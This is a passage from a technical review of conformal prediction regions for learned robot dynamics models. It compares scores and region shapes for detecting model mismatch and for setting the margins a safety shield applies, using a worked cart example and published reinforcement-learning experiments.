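| Split conformal prediction | 97.1%, 98.9 | 3.0%, 0.71 | 60.1%, 0.21 |
| Fixed optimised shape | 96.9%, 102.1 | 3.0%, 0.70 | 0.7%, 0.003 |

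The fixed optimised shape did worst on the multirotor. It fitted the original errors so tightly that it missed almost all the later ones. Adapting only the threshold restored much of the coverage, but the regions had 11 times the area of AdaptNC's. It is unclear how much of AdaptNC's smaller area is due to the shape of its regions. Its polytope also moves to wherever the recent residuals lie, and adding the recent average error to the prediction might have reduced the area by a similar amount. The comparison includes neither this correction nor an ellipse refitted on the same schedule.

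The coverage figures include trivial regions, which exclude nothing and so always count as covered. AdaptNC returned one in about a quarter of all steps, and DtACI in about a fifth. Without them, AdaptNC's coverage would be roughly 87% to 90% and DtACI's 75% to 90%. Tumu and colleagues do not state how trivial regions enter the average area. They suggest treating these regions as a sign of changing conditions and switching to a fallback controller. Otherwise, a shield using AdaptNC would have to block every action in about a quarter of the steps.

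Coverage also varied with the refitting interval. For the eight agents, it was 96.1% when refitting every 70 steps and 87.8% when refitting every 130. For wireless localisation, coverage was higher at the longer interval, rising from 89.6% at 15 steps to 93.7% at 50, so an engineer cannot tell in advance whether to lengthen or shorten the interval.

The theory concerns the miss rate as the number of steps, T, goes to infinity. Summing the updates of one copy shows that its miss rate differs from α by two terms. The first is the total change in the copy's level divided by γT, which vanishes because the level stays bounded. The second is the average disturbance caused by refitting and replay, which Tumu and colleagues prove also vanishes if three conditions hold.

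- Successive polytopes give nearly the same scores to the replayed observations.
- The thresholds shift by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in scores.
- Few replayed scores lie so close to the threshold that a small change turns a hit into a miss.

The proof that the polytope settles also assumes that the weighted residuals approach a fixed distribution and that the density estimate becomes exact. This is a strong assumption when the weights keep discounting old residuals. With γ = 0.05, the weighted data carry about as much information as 39 equally weighted residuals, however long the robot runs, so the polytope would keep fluctuating. Even if the assumptions hold, the result limits only the long-run average miss rate. A method could also achieve a 10% miss rate by returning the whole state space in nine of every ten steps and an empty region in the other.

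### What each shape costs at run time

A shield has to find the worst state in the region, for example the one closest to a wall. For a polytope, linear programming finds it exactly by maximising c · r subject to a_j · r ≤ b_j + q for every facet, where c points towards the wall. The polytope does not depend on the state or action, so the shield can solve this problem once for each wall and use the answer for every action it checks. AdaptNC changes q after every step, so a shield that uses it has to solve the problem again each time.

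Fitting the polytope takes longer than using it. On a desktop computer, AdaptNC's threshold update took less than 0.1 ms, while a refit took about 100 ms, which is a whole time step for the multirotor. Tumu and colleagues attribute most of the refit time to the density estimate, but the version without replay estimates a density in the same way and needed only 7 ms, so replay seems to be the main cause. The convex hull also limits the number of state components, because the time to compute it for n points in d dimensions grows roughly as n to the power d/2, rounded down. This is manageable for positions in a plane or in space, but not for a robot's full 17-component state.

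With kernel and flow scores, the shield can only test whether a given next state is in the region, by computing its score and comparing it with the threshold. For the kernel score, this takes about T² operations after a one-off preparation of about T³. Finding the worst state in the region is a nonconvex optimisation problem, and a local search may miss it. If a flow stretches distances by at most a factor M, the region lies within M·q of the image of the ball's centre, but for a deep network the provable value of M is usually far too large to be useful. The balls of PCP are easier to handle because the worst position error in a given direction is the furthest sample's error in that direction plus the radius.

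Sampling the boundary offers a partial remedy. Harris (2026), in *Flow-Based Conformal Predictive Distributions*, moves points towards the boundary along the gradient of the score,

dy/dt = −λ (s(y) − q) ∇s(y) / ‖∇s(y)‖².

The difference between a point's score and the threshold then shrinks as e^(−λt), regardless of the number of components, so points on either side of the region's boundary move towards it. The method needs no training and works with any sufficiently smooth score whose gradient does not vanish along the way. This condition can fail if the errors form a faint extra cluster, where a point can get stuck before it reaches the boundary.

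A shield could check each sampled boundary point against its safety requirement. One unsafe point is enough reason to block the action, but safe points do not prove that the boundary between them is safe. A small obstacle could also lie inside the region without touching its boundary. Harris also samples interior points by drawing a new random miscoverage level for each sample. If the levels are uniformly distributed, the samples follow a distribution that gives each conformal region its nominal probability. A planner can use these samples to estimate the probability of a collision, but the estimate depends on where the points start, because calibration determines only how much probability each region contains, not how that probability is spread within it.

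## Which model mismatches each score detects

Only the shield has to search a region for its worst state. A monitor scores a single observed transition, so it can use any of these scores. Calibration gives every score the same false-alarm rate, α, but the chance of an alarm after a mismatch depends on how the mismatch changes the residual. Meyer and Xu point out that reducing a vector to one number always discards information, and that different scores discard different parts.

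The alarm is a hypothesis test with false-alarm rate α, and its power is the probability of an alarm on a transition that the mismatch has affected. A power of 10% at α = 10% means that the monitor cannot detect the mismatch, because alarms are equally frequent with and without it.

### A constant shift in the cart's errors

Suppose a mismatch adds a constant vector μ to every residual and leaves the random part unchanged. With component bounds, the alarm goes off if at least one error exceeds its bound:

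P(alarm) = P(|r₁ + μ₁| > q₁ or … or |r_d + μ_d| > q_d).

Suppose the cart's position error shifts by two standard deviations, or 0.04 m. Under the scaled maximum, the position error then exceeds its bound in 56% of transitions, and the velocity error exceeds its bound in 6.5%. Both errors exceed their bounds in some transitions, so the alarm probability is 59%, less than the sum of these two rates.

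For the Mahalanobis distance, the rescaled errors u = L⁻¹r are independent with variance 1, and the shift moves their mean to L⁻¹μ. For Gaussian errors, the squared score then follows a noncentral chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom and noncentrality

λ = μᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ,

which is the squared Mahalanobis length of the shift. The power is the probability that this variable exceeds q². A position shift of 0.04 m moves u₁ by 2 and u₂ by (0 − 8 × 0.04)/0.12 ≈ −2.67, so λ is about 11.1 and the power is 92%.

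The table gives the power at α = 10% for four shifts, each of two standard deviations per affected component.

| Shift | Euclidean norm | Scaled maximum | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 10% | 59% | 92% |
| Velocity only | 64% | 59% | 92% |
| Both, same direction | 64% | 66% | 58% |
| Both, opposite directions | 64% | 95% | over 99.9% |

With position in metres, the Euclidean norm effectively tests only velocity. It misses the position shift but detects a velocity-only shift slightly better than the scaled maximum does, because none of its false alarms come from position.

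The Mahalanobis distance detects a shift in only one component well because the cart's position and velocity errors normally move together. A position error of 0.04 m usually comes with a velocity error of 0.32 m/s, so a position error without the velocity error is further evidence of a mismatch. When both errors shift in the direction of their correlation, they resemble the model's usual errors. The Mahalanobis length of this combined shift is only 2.1, compared with 3.3 for the position shift alone, and the scaled maximum is more likely to detect it.

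A stricter false-alarm rate widens the gap between the two scores for the position shift. At α = 1%, the Mahalanobis distance still detects the shift in 68% of transitions, and the scaled maximum detects it in about 23%.

If the engineer knew the direction of the shift, a test for that direction alone would detect it more often than either score. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 how to construct the most powerful test against a single alternative. For a shift in both components, this test adds the two errors, each divided by its standard deviation. Taking the absolute value of the sum, so that the test also covers the opposite sign, gives a power of 68%. For the position shift, the corresponding test uses the part of the position error that the velocity error does not predict, and its power is 95%. The best test depends on the direction of the shift, so no score can be best against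 every shift.

For Gaussian errors, a test based on the Mahalanobis distance has the same power against all shifts of equal Mahalanobis length, and no other test with the same false-alarm rate has a higher minimum power over those shifts. It is therefore a reasonable choice when the engineer doesn't know which mismatch to expect. However, a dangerous shift can have a small Mahalanobis length if ordinary errors often look like it, and the test then has little power to detect it.

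### One large change or many small ones

With more components, which score detects a mismatch better depends on whether the mismatch affects one component or all of them. For 17 independent Gaussian errors, again with α = 10%, the Mahalanobis distance detects a shift of three standard deviations in one error with probability 52%, and the scaled maximum detects it with probability 64%. Monitoring that component alone would detect it with probability 91%. If a shift of the same Euclidean norm is spread evenly, so that every error shifts by 0.73 standard deviations, the detection probability stays at 52% for the Mahalanobis distance but drops to 32% for the scaled maximum.

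The single large shift is harder to detect with the sum of squares because the sum also includes random fluctuations from the 16 unaffected errors. The standard deviation of their summed squares grows roughly as the square root of the number of components. With 100 components, the power against one shift of three standard deviations is 26% for the sum and 45% for the maximum. The maximum loses less power because its threshold rises slowly, from 2.74 standard deviations with 17 components to 3.28 with 100. But it depends only on the largest error, so it gains little power from many small shifts, which all add to the sum.

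*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a changepoint detector by Chen and colleagues that tracks each component separately and also aggregates evidence across components. The separate statistics detect changes in a few components, and the aggregate detects changes in many. A monitor can do something similar by running both a sum and a maximum, each at α/2. In the example with 17 components, the maximum at 5% detects the single large shift with probability 54%, and the sum at 5% detects the spread-out shift with probability 39%. The pair, with each score at 5%, detects each shift at least this often. It therefore avoids the maximum's low detection probability for the spread-out shift, but it detects that shift less often than the sum alone at level α.

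When errors are correlated, a score can multiply them by the inverse covariance matrix before taking the largest entry, as in a test that Tony Cai, Weidong Liu and Yin Xia proposed in 2014. Each entry is then proportional to the part of one error that the other errors do not predict. With each entry divided by its standard deviation, the score detects the cart's position shift with probability 94%, slightly more than the Mahalanobis distance. It detects a shift of both errors in the direction of their correlation with probability only 24%.

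Many detectors average over state components without accounting for the dilution this causes. *DEEDEE* computes an anomaly score for each component from a short window of observations and takes the mean. Its predecessor, DEXTER, does the same (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024, *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*). A fault in one of 20 sensors therefore has a weight of one twentieth in the final score.

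### Changes in spread and correlation

A mismatch can change the spread of the errors or the correlation between them without changing their mean. For example, a worn bearing might make the motion more erratic, and repairing a part might remove a shared cause that made two errors correlated. The table shows the cart's alarm probabilities when the mean error stays at zero.

| Change | Euclidean norm | Scaled maximum | Mahalanobis distance |
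|---|---|---|---|
| All errors double | 41% | 49% | 56% |
| Position errors double | 10% | 36% | 43% |
| Correlation falls from 0.8 to 0 | 10% | 13% | 37% |
| Correlation changes from 0.8 to −0.8 | 10% | 10% | 48% |

Because boxes ignore the signs of the errors, no choice of scales or copula levels would let one detect a reversed correlation.

All three scores detect only unusually large errors. If every error is halved, the Mahalanobis score exceeds its threshold in 0.01% of transitions instead of 10%. However, smaller errors can mean that a sensor is repeating old values or that the robot is barely moving. A second threshold at the low end of the calibration scores would detect unusually small errors, but it would use part of the false-alarm budget.

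A change in the direction of the errors is easier to detect if the score has some record of their usual directions. Tumu and colleagues refit the polytope to recent errors, which is a drawback for a monitor because the new errors stop causing alarms once the polytope fits them.

### How the model's own uncertainty can hide a mismatch

Suppose a monitor uses a normalised score and the cart moves onto gravel, where every error and the disagreement among the networks both triple. Each normalised error is then (3r)/(3σ̂) = r/σ̂, as before, so the alarm probability remains 10%, while the prediction region becomes three times as wide in every direction.

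The effect has a simple formula for the cart's Mahalanobis score. With two Gaussian errors, the squared score exceeds a value x with probability e^(−x/2). If the errors grow by a factor a and the predicted spread by a factor b, the alarm probability becomes

α^((b/a)²).

For errors three times as large and α = 10%, this gives the following values.

| Growth of the predicted spread | Alarm probability |
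|---|---|
| none | 77% |
| 1.73 times (the variance triples) | 46% |
| 3 times (the variance grows ninefold) | 10% |
| 5 times | 0.2% |

Masking is therefore complete only when the predicted standard deviation grows in proportion to the errors. If the predicted variance triples, the monitor still detects the change in almost half of the transitions. If the predicted standard deviation grows more than the errors do in unfamiliar states, alarms are rarer than under normal conditions.

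For a shield, the same behaviour is desirable, because coverage on gravel is still 90%. However, the monitor does not detect that the cart has left its familiar surroundings. The operator may want to know this even if the safety margin is still valid, for example because the cart now blocks most actions for a reason nobody has noticed.

Using the raw error instead distributes false alarms unevenly. On the track with 10% ice, a fixed covariance gives one threshold for both surfaces, so about 85% of the false alarms come from the ice, even though the calibration data include ice and nothing has changed since calibration. An operator would soon learn to ignore these alarms. A normalised score with an accurate spread would distribute the false alarms evenly over all transitions.

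### Monitoring error, normalised error and variance separately

Instead of choosing one score, the engineer can monitor the raw error, the normalised error and the ensemble variance. Comparing the three can help identify what kind of mismatch has occurred. Contreras and colleagues use the variance alone for their alarm, which can go off before the outcome is known.

| Raw error | Normalised error | Variance | Likely cause |
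|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | normal | the dynamics changed in a way the networks do not recognise |
| high | normal | high | unfamiliar state or action, with errors about as large as predicted |
| normal | normal or low | high | unfamiliar state or action, but still a good prediction |
| normal | high | low | an error that is unusual for a state the model normally predicts precisely |

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) makes a distinction that matches the table. An agent may reach a state that was rare in training although the environment is unchanged, or the environment may have a different transition function than in training. The variance can reveal an unfamiliar state, but not that the same state and action now lead to a different next state.

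A Bonferroni correction runs each of the three monitors at level α/3, which raises the minimum number of calibration transitions needed for finite thresholds from nine to 29. In the gravel example, the raw-error monitor then detects the change with probability 69%, compared with 77% at the full level α and 10% for the normalised score alone. For the cart's position shift, the correction lowers the power of the Mahalanobis distance from 92% to 82%.

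Engineers can use Holm's procedure, which Sture Holm published in 1979, to decide which of the three monitors' alarms to accept. It is less strict than Bonferroni, but the probability of accepting any false alarm is still at most α. The procedure compares the smallest p-value with α/3, the next with α/2 and the largest with α, and accepts alarms until a p-value exceeds its threshold. For p-values of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.5 at α = 10%, Bonferroni accepts only the alarm at 0.02, while Holm's procedure also accepts the one at 0.04.

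The engineer can also combine the three p-values into a single score by calibrating the smallest against its own distribution, using separate transitions to compute the p-values. Like the scaled maximum, this avoids the union bound.

### Which component caused the alarm

With component bounds, the monitor can immediately report which bound the error exceeded, and this usually identifies the right component. When the cart's position shifts by two standard deviations, the position error exceeds its bound in about 95% of the alarms. In the rest, only the velocity error exceeds its bound.

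The Mahalanobis distance combines all the errors, so a high score does not identify a component. Quality engineers have long faced the same problem with Hotelling's T², a closely related statistic for monitoring several measurements of a product at once. In 1995, Robert Mason, Nola Tracy and John Young proposed splitting T² into independent terms. One term measures a single component on its own, the next measures a second component given the first, and so on. For the cart, there are two orders:

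- position on its own, (r₁/0.02)², plus velocity given position, ((r₂ − 8r₁)/0.12)²;
- velocity on its own, (r₂/0.20)², plus position given velocity, ((r₁ − 0.08r₂)/0.012)².

Both sums equal the squared score. For a residual of 0.04 m and 0 m/s, the terms are 4 and 7.1 in the order that starts with position, and 0 and 11.1 in the order that starts with velocity. The first order attributes most of the score to velocity, because velocity did not increase along with position, while the second attributes all of it to position. Here, the terms for each component alone resolve the ambiguity. They are 4 for position and 0 for velocity, and the 90% limit for such a term is 2.7, so position is unusual and velocity is not.

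The squared score can exceed its threshold even when neither component is unusual. A residual of 0.024 m and −0.12 m/s has individual terms of 1.44 and 0.36, but its squared score is 8.2, above the threshold of 4.6. Such an alarm comes from the relation between the two errors, so replacing either sensor because of it would be premature.

For d components there are d · 2^(d−1) different terms, or about 1.1 million for 17 components. A practical shortcut is to compute only 34 of them, each component on its own and each component given all the others. With so many terms, some will look unusual by chance, so the limits need a correction such as Holm's.

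Even a correct decomposition identifies the component where the error appears, which may not be the one that failed. Suppose the cart's velocity sensor reads 0.20 m/s too high and each step lasts 0.2 s. The model then predicts a position 0.04 m too far ahead. The next velocity reading is too high by the same amount, so the velocity prediction seems accurate. The fault therefore appears as a position shift of two standard deviations, which the Mahalanobis distance usually detects and the Euclidean norm in metres does not.

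A constant offset in the position sensor is harder to detect. If the sensor reads too high, the model starts from a position that is too high and predicts a position that is too high by the same amount, and the next reading has the same offset. After the first step, the residual is the same as without the fault, so no score based on this residual can detect it.

### Experiments on changed dynamics

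Experiments in reinforcement learning show which of these effects matter in practice. Most report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random transition after the change scores higher than a random one before it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC averages over all thresholds, so it does not give the power at a particular α.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023), Haider, Roscher and colleagues trained ensembles of five probabilistic networks on four simulated robots. They drew 200 possible next states from each network and compared them with the observed next state by the mean squared error over all components, which ranks errors in the same order as the Euclidean norm. At a random time in each episode, they changed the robot's mass, altered its actions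 or applied an external force. For severe changes, the average AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 across the robots. For minor changes of about 1%, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.58.

Haider and colleagues consider the misses acceptable because the minor changes hardly affected the policy's reward. It is less clear that the misses are acceptable for a shield, since reward and safety can depend on different components. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that dynamics can change drastically without affecting the reward, but their tests exclude such cases.

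Nasvytis and colleagues later repeated the test on two of the robots (a cart balancing a pole and a jointed arm called Reacher) and reported the detector's AUC for each type of change.

| Change | Cart-pole, minor | Cart-pole, severe | Reacher, minor | Reacher, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions multiplied by a constant | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Constant added to actions | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
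| Noise added to actions | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Different body mass | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| External force | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

The detector missed even the severe change of mass in Reacher, possibly because mass affects the next state only while the arm accelerates, whereas an offset or a force acts at every step.

A high AUC did not always lead to an alarm. Nasvytis and colleagues also added up the scores over time and set the threshold so that 1% of normal episodes would cause a false alarm. On the cart-pole, this method detected severe changes after one to three steps on average. On Reacher, where episodes last about 200 steps, detection took more than 190 steps for three of the four severe changes with an AUC of at least 0.95, so the method missed most of them.

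DEXTER did better on most of the minor changes, with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.76. But in nine of ten comparisons, its AUC was higher for the minor change than for the severe version. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute its weakness on severe changes to the window of observations it needs, but the window does not explain why smaller changes should be easier to detect. The results on minor changes therefore need confirmation.

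Their main experiment changed only the dependence of the noise over time, not its overall strength. The ensemble's average AUC was 0.51 for a pure noise series, 0.59 for noise in the observations and 0.57 for noise in the dynamics. A score of a single residual contains no information about how successive residuals are related, much as the box cannot detect a reversed correlation. The one exception was Reacher with observation noise correlated from one step to the next, where the AUC was 0.81 to 0.87. Such exceptions can occur because the model predicts from a noisy observation, so the noise of two successive steps enters each residual.

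Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, found that sensor faults were easier to detect than changed dynamics. They tested seven simulated systems with four to 28 observed components and scored each prediction by the sum of the absolute errors. Averaged over four types of prediction model, the AUC was 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults and 0.77 to 0.83 for wind, altered gravity and altered body parts. The faults affected at most 20% of the components, so dilution should have made them harder to detect, but they were apparently large enough to outweigh it. The experiment does not isolate the effect of dilution, because the sensor faults and the changes in dynamics were not matched in size.

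Slow sensor drift was the exception among the faults. When Haider and colleagues tested their ensembles on the same four types of fault, the AUC was at least 0.99 for random noise and between 0.57 and 1.00 for drift. This fits the example of the position sensor, since a slowly growing offset is nearly the same before and after a step, so it largely cancels in the residual. Danesh and Fern found that predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead improved drift detection but made it harder to detect a sensor that suddenly read zero.

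The table compares scores from the same ensemble by their AUC for severe changes in the 2023 tests of Haider and colleagues.

| Score | Cart-pole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the predictions | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Likelihood of the observed state | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Error of sampled predictions | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Variance alone was no better than guessing on two of the four robots. Haider and colleagues suspect this is because the networks often make similar, overconfident mistakes after a change. The likelihood, which accounts for the predicted spread as a normalised score does, was slightly to clearly worse than the raw error. They attribute this to how likelihoods behave in many dimensions. Masking could also contribute, but the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

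These AUCs don't depend on a threshold, and choosing one proved difficult. Haider and colleagues tried the largest score from five normal validation episodes. This worked on three robots but was too high for HalfCheetah, whose episodes have 1,000 steps instead of 150 or 200. The difference follows from conformal prediction, where setting the threshold at the largest of n exchangeable scores corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 1/(n + 1). That is about 0.02% for HalfCheetah's 5,000 validation steps and 0.1% for the other robots' 750 to 1,000. These rates are approximate because successive steps are not exchangeable. Danesh and Fern set their alarm threshold by hand, and between 9% and 18% of normal time steps caused false alarms, a rate they could have chosen by calibrating the threshold.

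An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simulated robot arm picking up a box, and changed the task in five ways. A detection counted only if it came early enough that stopping the arm would keep the box from falling. The per-step threshold was the 99th percentile of the scores on normal data. The table compares the dynamics ensemble with a detector that measures how far each state is from the nearest training state.

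| Change | AUC, ensemble | In time, ensemble | In time, nearest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 0.99 | 98% | 83% |
| Heavier box | 0.78 | 43% | 10% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 0.98 | 81% | 58% |
| Box near the table's edge | 0.77 | 75% | 92% |
| Moving box | 0.98 | 29% | 18% |

The ensemble had its clearest advantage with the heavier box, which looks normal until the robot lifts it. The distance to known states worked better for a box near the table's edge, which follows the usual dynamics but is in an unusual place. With the moving box, an AUC of 0.98 was of little use because the arm had to stop about 20 steps before the accident on average, and most alarms came later than that.

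The ensemble also raised many alarms without an accident to justify them, at an average rate of 81%. Some of these correctly detected harmless changes. Others are expected at this threshold, since a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step gives a 39% chance of at least one over 50 independent steps.

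## How the region's shape decides which actions a shield permits

A shield permits an action only if the whole prediction region is safe. The simplest safety requirement is a linear limit, a·x ≤ b, where x is the next state, a is a vector of weights and b is a number. For a wall at 2.00 m, a = (1, 0) and b = 2.00 m, because the limit depends only on position.

The next state is the prediction x̂ plus the residual r. The limit therefore holds throughout the region if a·x̂ + a·r ≤ b for every residual r in it. The only property of the region that matters is the largest value of a·r, which is the shield's margin:

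m = max a·r over all residuals r in the region.

The shield permits an action if a·x̂ ≤ b − m. For the wall, m is the distance by which the region extends ahead of the predicted position. How far the region extends backwards, or towards higher and lower speeds, does not affect m.

The three common shapes have simple formulas:

- for a ball of radius q, m = q · √(a₁² + … + a_d²);
- for a box with half-widths q₁, …, q_d, m = |a₁|q₁ + … + |a_d|q_d;
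- for an ellipsoid with covariance matrix Σ̂ and threshold q, m = q · √(aᵀΣ̂a).

The box's worst case is at a corner, where every component has its largest permitted error at once. For the ellipsoid, aᵀΣ̂a is the variance of a·r, so the margin is q standard deviations of the error in the limited quantity. In one example by Johnstone and Cox, the random costs of two options have mean zero, variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and q = 2. An equal split between the options has a variance of 0.75, so its worst cost is 2 × √0.75 ≈ 1.73, compared with 1.91 for a split of 10% and 90%.

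Other convex shapes usually require solving an optimisation problem instead of evaluating a formula. *End-to-End Conformal Calibration for Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2024) treats boxes and ellipsoids as special cases of one family of scores and proposes neural networks to represent more general convex sets. It describes a trade-off between how general the shapes are and how hard the resulting worst-case problem is to solve.

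### The cart in front of a wall

Suppose the cart would stop 0.05 m short of the wall if it took action 0. Actions range from −1 to 1, and each unit moves the cart 0.1 m closer to the wall. With a margin of m metres, the shield permits all actions up to (0.05 − m)/0.1. Permissiveness, the share of actions that a shield permits, is then 0.5 + 5 · (0.05 − m) when this is between 0 and 1, so each extra centimetre of margin lowers it by five percentage points.

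The last column of the table gives the probability that the cart reaches the wall if the predicted position is exactly at the shield's limit.

| Score | Area (m·m/s) | Margin | Permitted actions | Risk at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm | 0.343 | 0.330 m | 0% | almost 0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.0347 | 0.043 m | 54% | 1.6% |
| Bonferroni box | 0.0615 | 0.039 m | 55% | 2.5% |
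| Scaled maximum | 0.0545 | 0.037 m | 57% | 3.2% |
| Absolute position error | infinite | 0.033 m | 59% | 5% |
| Signed position error | infinite | 0.026 m | 62% | 10% |

Of the four bounded regions, the ellipse has the smallest area but not the smallest margin, because it extends further along the position axis than either box. The two regions with infinite area permit the most actions, because they leave velocity unbounded and avoiding the wall does not require a velocity bound.

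The last row uses the signed error r₁ as the score, so an error counts as bad only when the cart ends up further along than predicted. The region contains every position up to 0.026 m ahead of the prediction, at any velocity. *On some practical challenges of conformal prediction* (2025) obtains such one-sided regions for a single outcome in full conformal prediction. A user can change the parameters of its score to get all values below a bound, all values above a bound, or an interval.

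Any region with 90% coverage has a margin of at least the 90% quantile of a·r. Every residual r in a region with margin m satisfies a·r ≤ m. If the region has 90% coverage, this inequality holds with probability at least 90%, so m cannot be below that quantile. For the cart's position, the quantile is 1.282 × 0.02 metres, or 0.026 metres.

The choice of score affects which actions the shield permits only near the wall. With 0.20 m of room, the shield permits all actions under every score in the table except the Euclidean norm. Under the Euclidean norm in metres, it permits no actions until the cart has 0.23 m of room, and it permits all actions only from 0.43 m.

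The same reasoning limits the value of regions with gaps. Johnstone and Cox cite a result by Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues that in convex robust optimisation, the convex hull of an uncertainty set can replace the set itself. For a linear limit, this holds because filling a gap does not change the largest value of a·r. On the cart whose wheels either grip or slip, the two small ellipses require a margin of 0.143 m in front of a wall. The box has nearly ten times their area but requires only 0.130 m. The single ellipse requires 0.198 m, and the signed position error requires 0.117 m. The gap between the clusters would help only if an obstacle could fit inside it.

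### Limits that combine position and velocity

A shield that checks only the next position may let the cart approach the wall so fast that no later action can stop it in time. A better requirement limits the position plus 0.5 s times the velocity, which is where the cart would be after coasting for half a second. The weights on position and velocity are then (1, 0.5).

In other tasks, the velocity term has the opposite sign. A cart that needs momentum to climb a ramp must move faster as it nears the ramp, so the limit applies to its position minus 0.5 s times its velocity. The table gives the margins for both cases.

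| Score | Position + 0.5 s × velocity | Position − 0.5 s × velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm | 0.369 m | 0.369 m |
| Bonferroni box | 0.235 m | 0.235 m |
| Scaled maximum | 0.222 m | 0.222 m |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.250 m | 0.182 m |
| Signed error of the limited quantity | 0.149 m | 0.109 m |

The cart's errors tend to add up with the plus sign and partly cancel with the minus sign, because a cart that is ahead of its predicted position is usually also moving faster than predicted. Only the ellipse and the signed error reflect this difference. The box has the same margin in both cases, because it always allows for the corner where the combined error is worst.

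For the cart, the box from the scaled maximum has a smaller margin than the ellipse whenever a limit gives position and velocity weights of the same sign. If the signs differ, the ellipse has the smaller margin unless position or velocity contributes less than about 8% of the box's margin. If the correlation were −0.8, the results for same and opposite signs would swap.

Many shields enforce several limits at once. If the cart has a wall ahead and a forward speed limit, the engineer can use the score

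s = max(r₁/0.02, r₂/0.20),

which is the scaled maximum without the absolute values. Its 90% threshold is 1.49, so the margins are 0.030 m and 0.30 m/s. Both are 19% smaller than those of the box, which also guards against errors in the harmless directions. For limits with weights a₁, a₂ and so on, the corresponding score is the largest signed error a_k·r, each divided by its own scale. The region then has one flat side for each limit.

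Adding a limit can only raise this threshold if the scales stay the same. An ellipsoid is the extreme case because it bounds the error in every direction at once, including directions in which the shield enforces no limit.

### How margins grow with the number of components

Bounding every direction requires a wide margin when the state has many components. For 17 independent Gaussian errors at 90% coverage, a limit on a single component requires a margin of 4.98 standard deviations of that component's error with the ellipsoid. The margin falls to 2.74 with the box, even though the box has about 36 times the ellipsoid's volume. With the signed error, it is 1.28.

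A typical residual with 17 components has a Mahalanobis length of about √17, or 4.1, spread over all of them. The threshold has to exceed this length, so the ellipsoid also contains residuals with their whole length in one component. It therefore extends 4.98 standard deviations towards the wall, although an error that large occurs only about once in three million transitions and the permitted rate is one in ten.

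If the cart's position were one of 17 such components, with the same standard deviation of 0.02 m, the ellipsoid would need a margin of 0.100 m and the box would need 0.055 m. In front of the wall, the shield would permit 25% of the actions with the ellipsoid and 48% with the box. It would still permit 62% with the signed position error, because that score does not depend on the other components.

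The ellipsoid gives a smaller margin than the box when a limit combines many components. For a limit on the sum of k components whose errors have equal spread, the box's margin is 2.74k standard deviations and the ellipsoid's is 4.98√k. The box's margin is smaller for up to three components, and the ellipsoid's is smaller for four or more. For the sum of all 17, the box's margin is 46.6 standard deviations and the ellipsoid's is 20.5.

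A ball can be a reasonable choice if the score uses only position. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), a controller for a robot that balances on a single ball, uses the distance between an obstacle's actual and predicted positions as its score, so the threshold is the radius of a ball around the predicted position. This shape is reasonable because both position components are in metres and the obstacle can stray towards the robot from any side.

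### The adaptive shield of Kwon and colleagues

The shield of Kwon and colleagues derives its margin from the error of the whole state. It measures safety with a function ν, here called the safety value, which is positive when the requirement holds. For obstacles, the safety value is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a required distance. For a permitted area, it is the distance to the area's edge minus a small tolerance.

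1. It computes the current safety value. If this exceeds a fixed distance, larger than the robot can move in one step, the policy acts freely.
2. Otherwise, the policy proposes N actions, and the transition model predicts the next state for each.
3. The shield computes the safety value of each predicted state and subtracts 2LΓ. Here L is the Lipschitz constant of ν, and Γ is the conformal bound on the prediction error.
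4. If some results are positive, the shield picks at random among the best few of these actions. If none are, it takes the action with the highest result.

The factor 2 accounts for two errors, because the robot and the obstacle may each be closer to the other than predicted. The proof takes both positions from the predicted state and bounds each error by Γ, which bounds the norm of the entire state error. Γ therefore covers velocities and every other state component, although the requirements in the navigation tasks depend only on position.

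A margin of 2Γ is valid for any norm and for many requirements, but it can be far too large. For the cart in metres and at 90% coverage, Γ would be 0.330 m and the margin 0.660 m, compared with the 0.026 m that a wall requires. Half of the 0.660 m allows for an error in the wall's position, which is unnecessary if the shield has an exact map. The factor of 2 is also larger than necessary in some cases. If the robot's and the obstacle's positions are separate entries of the state and the norm is Euclidean, the squares of the two errors add up to at most Γ². The errors then add up to at most √2 · Γ, so a factor of √2 is enough.

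Kwon and colleagues also tested the shield on the simulated HalfCheetah robot, with the speed limit lowered from 3.0 to 2.0. The limit applies to only one of the 17 components of the robot's state. If the prediction errors of these components were independent and had equal spread, a Euclidean bound at the 2% level would be 5.57 standard deviations, or 11.1 if doubled. A one-sided bound on speed alone, at the same level, would be 2.05 standard deviations.

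#### Tests in Safe-Gym

The main experiments used Safe-Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with safety constraints. Two robots, Point and Car, each performed four tasks: reaching a goal, pressing a button, pushing an object and driving in a circle, while avoiding hazards or staying inside a boundary. Gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction changed from one episode to the next, and the robot could not observe them. During training, Kwon and colleagues multiplied these quantities by factors between 0.3 and 1.7. For the harder tests, the factors were between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, and three of the tasks had two extra hazards.

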